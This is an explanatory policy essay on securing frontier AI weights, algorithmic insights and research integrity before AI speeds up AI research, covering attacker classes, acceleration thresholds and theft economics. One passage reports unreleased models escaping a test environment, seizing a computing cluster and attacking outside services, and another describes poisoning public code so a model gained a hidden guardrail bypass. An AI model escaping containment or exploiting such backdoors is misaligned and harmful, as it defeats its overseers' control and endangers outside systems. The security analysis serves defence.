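# Security measures that must be in place before AI systems accelerate AI research

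## What there is to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI company builds models about as capable as any in existence. Its security protects those models, and the knowledge and laboratories behind them, from theft and tampering. Companies have always had commercial reasons for this protection, and they now have two more. First, a capable model in the wrong hands might help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen. Second, AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI research. If they come to speed up that research a great deal, a thief who copies one can also use it to help develop the next model.

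### How AI research works, and what AI systems do in it

A frontier model is built from computing power (compute), data and algorithms, and much of the research is a search for better algorithms. To test an idea, such as a new way of cleaning the training text, engineers write the code, train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. If the gain holds up in larger models, the idea goes into the next big training run, in which thousands of specialised chips in a computing cluster adjust the model's internal numbers. Cheaper rounds of post-training then turn the raw model into something people can use.

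Large training runs are expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The final run can be a small part of the total cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and trial experiments. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

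The research improves efficiency. The same sequel reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year, so a company with this year's techniques gets nearly three times as much out of the same chips as it did a year ago.

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the work into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI systems are further along with the engineering. Anthropic's researchers found that the company's models now clearly beat people at a task of speeding up model training when both are given the same fixed time. The evidence on taste is thinner. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's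 models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers by 23 percent, with five to seven days each. The gap is large, but two people and one problem make a small sample, and most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, about its own models.

Some AI systems already carry out the whole research cycle. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. Such a pipeline may still produce mediocre ideas, so its existence does not show how much faster a leading company could do research with one.

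### From helpful tool to full automation

For security, the speed of research matters more than the share of tasks that AI systems perform. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time, and an AI assistant makes it five times faster while the other work takes as long as before, the project takes 68 percent of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. AI that speeds up research by this much or less is a helpful tool.

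The onset is the point at which AI systems begin to substantially speed up AI research. The working threshold is twice the pace expected without them, so that a company makes two years of progress in one. People still direct the research at that point and may still do much of it.

Full automation of AI research, meaning that AI systems could replace a leading company's whole research staff at competitive cost, would come later than the onset, if it comes. Public argument tends to be about full automation, but the onset does not require it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter whose premise, as IFP reads it, is that the companies are close to full automation. IFP finds some empirical support for that premise, but also allows that full automation might do no more than keep progress on its current trend. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner,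 Beers and colleagues (2026), describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and attributes the inference that full automation is on its way to "some observers".

Measurements conflict on whether AI systems have already begun to accelerate AI research. Anthropic's own tests suggest that capabilities have grown faster with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

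### Weights, insights and integrity

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. RAND concentrated on weights in 2024 because they contain the result of all the spending on compute, data and research. To run a stolen model, the thief needs some chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights themselves may partly reveal. RAND put the running cost at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also avoids the company's safeguards, because nobody monitors a copy on the thief's own machines and the thief can train away the model's refusals.

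Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include everything from network design to tricks for running the finished model cheaply, but exclude weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a sentence or two and carried out in someone's memory. Short insights can be just as valuable. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimates that the most important information from a month of research fits in ten kilobytes of text, and counts a theft as successful if the thief gets one kilobyte of it. Stealing the weights means moving about two terabytes, which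 is two billion times as much (Dean's text has "around a million", which appears to be a slip).

A stolen research insight is less immediately useful than a stolen set of model weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to act on it. But the insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, which no single set of weights does directly.

Integrity is the assurance that nobody has secretly altered the models, the training data or the research results. An attacker can violate it without stealing anything, and people who notice bad results may blame the wrong cause. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets too little attention. Its example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025, working alone, planted malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1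 model learned from. This gave users a hidden way around the model's safety guardrails. In a research programme that relies on AI systems, an altered model could also compromise its successor, because it may be writing the code and interpreting the results used to develop it.

The three overlap. Anyone who gets the weights can learn some of the techniques used to make them, and an intruder with permission to change a file may do more harm than one who can only copy it. They still need different defences. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can hardly do the same with what its researchers know.

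### Five classes of attacker

No company can secure any of this against everybody, so it is more useful to ask how strong an attacker a given defence can withstand. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a corresponding security level for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added a second scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

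| Class | Typical attackers | Team | Duration | Budget, up to | Level, and what RAND claims for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | 1 person, limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority jobs | 1 capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
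| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on routine operations | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most routine operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

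The classes are not evenly spaced. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and the leading states can each run only a handful of OC5 operations a year, compared with more than a hundred at OC4.

OC3 is an odd mixture. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but is already inside. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same. How hard the insider problem is comes out in a sum that Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, did for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. (The sum treats the employees as independent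 of one another, and 98 percent is Nevo's assumption, though Nevo doubts that any chief executive could honestly claim as much for 50 people.)

Attackers will also move between classes. RAND defined each class by comparison with a human team, so an amateur whose AI system does the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3, whatever the amateur paid for it. According to an essay on SL5 in IFP's *Launch Sequence* collection, AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own.

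None of the classes quite describes an attacker that the company built itself. The insider class comes nearest, but RAND had employees in mind. In July 2026, according to IFP, instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### What a security level promises

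A security level is a judgement about which class of attacker a company could probably resist. To decide which measures each level needs, RAND had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each class. It assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against, then adjusted the result after further rounds of expert comment. The resulting list of measures for each level is an estimated minimum. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company could implement every measure and still fail to stop an attacker of the matching class.

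The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thinks the evidence is clear that standard industry practice does not protect against states. But Nevo also finds the view that no defence can work somewhat too pessimistic, because capable states are known to have wanted some secrets and not obtained them. In 2024, RAND's view was that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

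Dean defines "likely" as a 95 percent chance that a given security level withstands one attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. If fourteen such attempts were independent, the chance that all of them would fail is 0.95 to the power of 14, or slightly less than half. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the first may well stop the next, but the difference between one attempt and many still matters against states that can mount a hundred operations a year.

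Strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. Excellent network security does little to protect the weights if a second, less guarded copy exists. Both ladders also grade protection against theft. RAND left integrity largely outside the scope of each report, so reaching SL4 does not show that a company is particularly resistant to someone who wants to corrupt its research without stealing anything.

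### Why the date matters

Once model weights are stolen, nobody can call back the copies, so improving security afterward helps less than it does with most other kinds of security failure. A bank that loses money to fraud, for example, can change its procedures and carry on. In 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's clients posted a Mistral model on a public site, and Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader might add an attribution. Mistral could treat the leak lightly because the model was not its best. A similar leak after AI systems begin to accelerate AI research would release a model that can do research.

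A company also cannot build the missing defences quickly once it sees the need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks among the ISL4 and ISL5 measures that take long preparation, in some cases years. Acceleration makes the delay worse. If a protection takes two years to build and work on it starts on the day of the onset, a company moving at twice the normal pace will have made four years' worth of normal progress behind its old defences by the time the new one works. Better defences also won't undo hidden tampering from before the onset, and by the time they arrive, AI systems may have built a good deal on top of it.

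The protections that matter are the ones already working when AI starts to accelerate AI research. While AI is still only a helpful tool, a company has to decide which protections it needs for its model weights, its insights and the integrity of its research, and which class of attacker they must withstand.

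## How to tell that AI has begun to speed up AI research

A company that promises to have certain defences working before AI speeds up AI research needs a way to tell when that point is near. The speed of AI research can't be measured directly, but people can observe a chain of effects in which AI systems take over some of the work, researchers get more done, training techniques improve faster, and better models arrive sooner. Evidence of the early effects is quick to collect, but it can look dramatic even when progress has hardly sped up. The pace at which models improve is closer to what matters for security, but measuring it takes months of data.

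### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, includes a capability threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI research.

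Replacing the whole staff amounts to full automation of AI research. The speed-up threshold is closer to the point where AI begins to accelerate research, and Anthropic defines it in more detail. The threshold is crossed when three conditions hold. First, the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Second, the new rate is also twice the fastest the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Third, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Crossing the threshold requires much stronger security.

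Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate far more than doubles the gain. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A company moving at twice that rate makes two such years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The progress multiplier is the number of months of progress, at the pace of human researchers alone, that a company makes in one calendar month. Anthropic's threshold is a multiplier of two.

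Anthropic warns in a footnote against confusing this with a doubling of researchers' productivity, since doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

AI can speed up coding more than it speeds up research as a whole, largely because experiments need chips. An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still need a week on a crowded computing cluster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Researchers with ten times as many ideas ready to test would be competing for the same machines.

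By a rough calculation, ten times as much research labour would only about double the speed of algorithmic progress. Suppose that labour makes up a third of research spending, in line with an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of training models, and that compute for experiments makes up the rest. In a standard economic model, each input's share of spending determines how much it contributes, so ten times the labour multiplies research effort by the cube root of ten, about 2.15. Suppose also that algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor as research effort increases. The usual threefold yearly gain from algorithms then becomes 3 to the power of 2.15, or about 10.7-fold. Training compute still grows threefold a year, because the extra labour does not produce more chips.

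| Labour multiplied by | Research effort multiplied by | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from training compute | Combined yearly gain | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 10.7-fold | 3-fold | 32-fold | 1.58 |
| 27 | 3 | 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

Under these assumptions, doubling everyone's productivity speeds up progress by 13 percent, and a company would need 27 times the labour to reach Anthropic's doubling. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Nobody knows how well labour can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate this, and they report that it was inconclusive. If labour cannot substitute for experiments at all, adding more of it achieves nothing once the clusters are full. But better models can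 bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and then compute would grow faster than the table assumes.

### Early signs

Most published figures describe how much of the work AI does. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its merged code, the code that engineers accept into the company's own software (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, 2026). In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Anthropic measured both figures itself, and the second depends heavily on what the company counts as leading. Neither figure measures how fast research is moving, and the first covers only coding, which is one part of the work.

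Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures for speed, which vary widely. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model gives a productivity gain of roughly four times, based on what staff reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Lines of code are the easiest to inflate, because a model can produce long code as easily as short code. All three figures describe the productivity of researchers and engineers, so even an accurate one would overstate the effect on progress if compute is scarce.

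In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large that share is, so it could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

Companies also test what their models can do in research, which can reveal an ability before it has changed the pace of work. As models improve, these tests become saturated, meaning that a model solves nearly every problem and a stronger one cannot score much higher. The remaining tests can also give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging.

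### Asking the researchers

When models score too high for tests to measure further progress, a company can ask its researchers what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low" because the company judged Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, to be far from fully automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had already saturated, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

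METR reviewed that part of the report and had access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee could choose it while believing the chance was 49 percent, which would hardly justify a rating of "very low". Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed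 them hard, but noted that following up only with people whose answers imply high risk can bias the results downward.

The survey's wording may have biased employees' answers in the same direction. The survey included a statement that their answers would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that the company did not expect to see. Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 percent.

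METR also noted that Anthropic had tried to show only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that AI could speed up progress dramatically before it can do that. In METR's example, AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people still choose the overall direction. A company that checks only for full automation would miss this speed-up, even if its survey were perfect.

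METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from public use arrives only after release, so it is of little help in deciding what protection a new model needs.

The review has two versions. In the original, METR also objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, because one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. The updated version omits this objection and a minor one, that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's tools. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points. Both versions include the criticisms of the survey and of the argument, and METR recommends that readers use the original. Anthropic could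 have vetoed publication but allowed it without removing anything.

### Measuring progress itself

Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve, rather than how researchers work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score, and a steeper rise in that score would suggest faster progress. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, the index did not show the speed-up that Anthropic's own tests did. This may be partly because Epoch AI and Anthropic can test different models. Outside groups can't normally test a model until it is released, and some models never are. In August, Anthropic revealed that its staff were heavily using a more capable model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

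Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull, the company judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It therefore concluded that it had not crossed its threshold, and rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident than before, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes to the company's best internal tests having trouble keeping up with its models.

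*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, describes a test in which models look for the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved. Model 2 found 62.8 percent of them, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. On the company's version of the capabilities index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about one month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the improvement, because Anthropic may have built the model for internal work rather than general use. If so, an index of general ability is likely to miss the kind of model that speeds up research.

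METR published a newer, higher estimate on 5 November 2026, using unreleased test scores, data on computing power and staff interviews that Anthropic had provided. METR put the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). It found that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase, AI alone accounts for a multiplier of about 1.7.

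This would put Anthropic at or close to the onset, even though its researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls in October, a few employees gave much higher numbers, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The two findings are compatible, because in the rough calculation above, 12 times the labour produces a progress multiplier of only about 1.6. But a few answers to an informal poll are weak evidence, and the close match may well be a coincidence.

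METR's estimate has weaknesses. Diario Popular reports that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but finding it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against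 its own policy.

### Will the acceleration last?

A company can double its pace of research without being able to keep accelerating. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help researchers find still better algorithms. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. The product of three quantities has to exceed one: the return to research effort, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

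From earlier studies, they put the return to research effort at about 1. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using Epoch's index as the scale. If *x* is the increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, the condition becomes:

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1

So *x* has to be more than about 0.15, meaning each extra point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, which gives a product of about 0.6, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. The 9 percent is a rough figure based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and they find that the effect has been growing recently. The estimate is also not entirely independent of METR's work, since Cunningham works there.

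A speed-up can also run out. AI systems may be very good at improving one part of model training, such as the code that controls how efficiently the chips run. If that code already achieves 50 percent of the possible efficiency, further improvements can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. In its early months, it could look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

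### The delay before anyone can be sure

The most reliable way to tell a temporary spurt from a lasting acceleration is to wait for more models and measure again, but waiting is risky if the acceleration is real. METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined a change that had been building since October 2025. Even with about a year of data, the confidence interval extended from well below a doubling to well above it.

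Reporting adds further delay. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days earlier. If the pace doubled the day after one report's cut-off date, the next regular report could come up to seven months later. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of the company determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But the 30 days start only once the company reaches that conclusion, and its tests are becoming a weaker basis for doing so.

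Suppose a company needs nine months to confirm that its pace of research has doubled. By then it has made as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the old pace, and it has not yet begun work on any missing defences. Measuring more carefully makes the confirmation more reliable but delays it further.

Anthropic's wording allows the company to act sooner, because the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic also suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. METR recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which could reveal a change before it shows up in finished models. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish similar figures, including the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems.

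These early indicators will sometimes raise a false alarm, and a company that acts on one will pay for strong security sooner than it needed to. But measurements of progress can only show afterwards whether the defences were ready in time, so a company has to decide to start building them based on earlier, less certain evidence.

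## Why theft costs more once AI speeds up research

The main reason to start building strong security on early evidence, despite the risk of a false alarm, is that a theft does much more damage after the onset than before it. The argument has five premises:

1. One developer is ahead of its rivals.
2. Once AI speeds up that developer's research, its lead grows faster.
3. A thief who copies its best model closes the gap at once, and can then use the model to speed up research of its own.
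4. Rivals have no easier way to get the same result.
5. It does harm if they get it.

The arithmetic is simple and sound. It is less certain how much a thief with few chips could do with the model, and whether rivals need to steal anything when they already copy so much by other means.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Most measurements compare American developers with Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that every model to top its Capabilities Index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Its table ends in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which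 anyone can download, were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could now grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to rent chips abroad and to copy American models.

Test scores make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a 6 percent gap in June 2026, as measured by Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures don't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a few points can take months to gain when all the leading models score near the top of a test.

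Estimates of the gap in computing power vary more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US computing power at about five times China's, IFP at about ten times, and the nonprofit 80,000 Hours at about sixteen times. IFP estimates that the gap in production is much wider, at 50 to 100 times. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by buying American chips legally, smuggling them, or renting them in foreign data centres.

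### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration, and its round numbers are not a forecast. It measures progress in months at the old pace, meaning the pace of human researchers alone. On the day of the onset, a leader is 6 months ahead of its rival. From then on the leader has a progress multiplier of 3, while the rival stays at 1. Each calendar month, the leader makes three months of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap grows by two. After twelve months, the lead is:

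6 + (3 − 1) × 12 = 30 months

The rival gains 6 months of progress if it steals the leader's best model on the day AI starts to speed up research, and 30 months if it steals the leader's best model a year later.

Published measurements would miss most of this growth. They usually report what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, calls the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was where the rival is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current position. In the example, the rival after a year is where the leader was ten months earlier. The reported lag would be ten months, within the range Epoch AI has already seen, but at its own pace the rival would need 30 months to reach the leader's position at that point.

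A rival that steals the model can also use it to speed up its own research. Without a theft, the lead would reach 54 months by the end of the second year. The table shows what happens if the rival steals the model at the end of the first year, for different amounts of speedup.

| Thief's multiplier after the theft | Leader's lead one year later | Cost of the theft to the leader by then | Time until the lead is back to 30 months |
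|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 36 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 42 months | 30 months |
| 3 | None | 54 months | Never |
| 4 | Thief leads by 12 months | 66 months | Never |

If the thief's multiplier stays below 3, the leader pulls ahead again, and the theft is a serious setback rather than a defeat. At 3, the two stay level, and above 3, the thief takes the lead and keeps it.

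Theft can help even a slow thief if the race ends soon afterward. Suppose one side reaches a decisive capability three months after the theft, ending the race. A leader that would have been 36 months ahead is then only 6 months ahead, even if the thief gets no acceleration (a multiplier of 1). If that thief could steal a fresh copy every six months, it would never be more than 12 months behind.

The defences should be in place before the lead grows. An early theft takes only 6 months of progress, but it gives the thief the accelerator a year sooner. If the thief can use the model as well as the leader can, the 30-month lead never develops, and by the end of the first year the leader has lost as much as it would have lost to a theft on the last day of that year.

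### Stale copies and scarce chips

Faster research also makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. At a multiplier of 3, the leader makes as much progress in two months as it used to make in six. If a thief needs two months to get the stolen model running, the model is six months of progress behind by the time it is first used. Before the onset, the same delay would have put it only two months behind. This helps the leader, but most of the loss remains, because in the example the theft still reduces the gap from 34 months to 6. The leader's newer models will probably also speed up research more than the stolen one does, whereas the table assumes that both multipliers stay constant.

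A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle for the thief. Each AI researcher is a running copy of the model, which needs chips, and so do the experiments it designs. The earlier rough calculation, in which labour makes up a third of research spending, gives some idea of the effect. In that calculation, a multiplier of 3 requires 125 times the original research labour. (The cube root of 125 is 5, so algorithms improve five times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, and the average of 5 and 1 is 3.) If the thief has as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips, it gets a tenth of the labour, or 12.5 times the original amount, and its multiplier is about 1.7. With a fifth of the chips the multiplier is about 2, and with a sixteenth it is about 1.5.

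The published estimates of the computing gap all put the thief between the second and third rows of the table. The leader loses 36 to 42 months of progress to the theft within a year, but can still pull away. These multipliers may be too high, because a thief short of chips would have to divert some from its experiments to run the stolen model.

DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A state-backed thief facing the same shortage could serve no customers and use every chip for research. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect single training runs less than they affect a whole AI ecosystem. Running thousands of AI researchers around the clock would take a lot of computing power, so the controls would probably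 restrict it more than they restrict a single training run.

The thief may also lose an advantage it had as a follower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding close behind another, who can keep the same speed with less effort. For example, these developers can adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work. A thief that has caught up has fewer proven techniques to adopt, so it might struggle to keep up even its old pace.

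None of this guarantees that the thief stays slower. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that if China stole a system that could automate research, its superior energy infrastructure and willingness to build at scale could shift the balance of technological power in its favour. Building the data centres would take time, but the thief could use the stolen model in the meantime.

### Catching up without theft

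In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which concluded that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown it could close the gap quickly. If rivals can do that without stealing weights, protecting the weights seems less urgent.

One way developers who are behind catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and, if possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

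*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) of distilling American models. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, they get around regional restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and spreading requests over pools of accounts. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies conclude that distillation significantly shortens development and is the core of these companies' strategy.

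The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also lists R1 as one of two models DeepSeek trained on this material, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the evidence that it is the core of Chinese AI. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of R1's training where the model imitates good answers. But CNAS acknowledges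 that outsiders can't properly measure how much the labs benefited. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, and outside analysts have neither the model nor the data.

Beren (2026), whose company trains on other models' outputs, thinks in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that people have greatly exaggerated the benefit of doing so. In this account, copied answers mostly give a model a starting point for reasoning, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. DeepSeek showed that this starting point is optional by training a version of R1 without it, though the process was less efficient. Beren also thinks Chinese companies could pay local experts to write training data, and that they copy models because it is cheaper.

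Chinese critics object to the accusation itself. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

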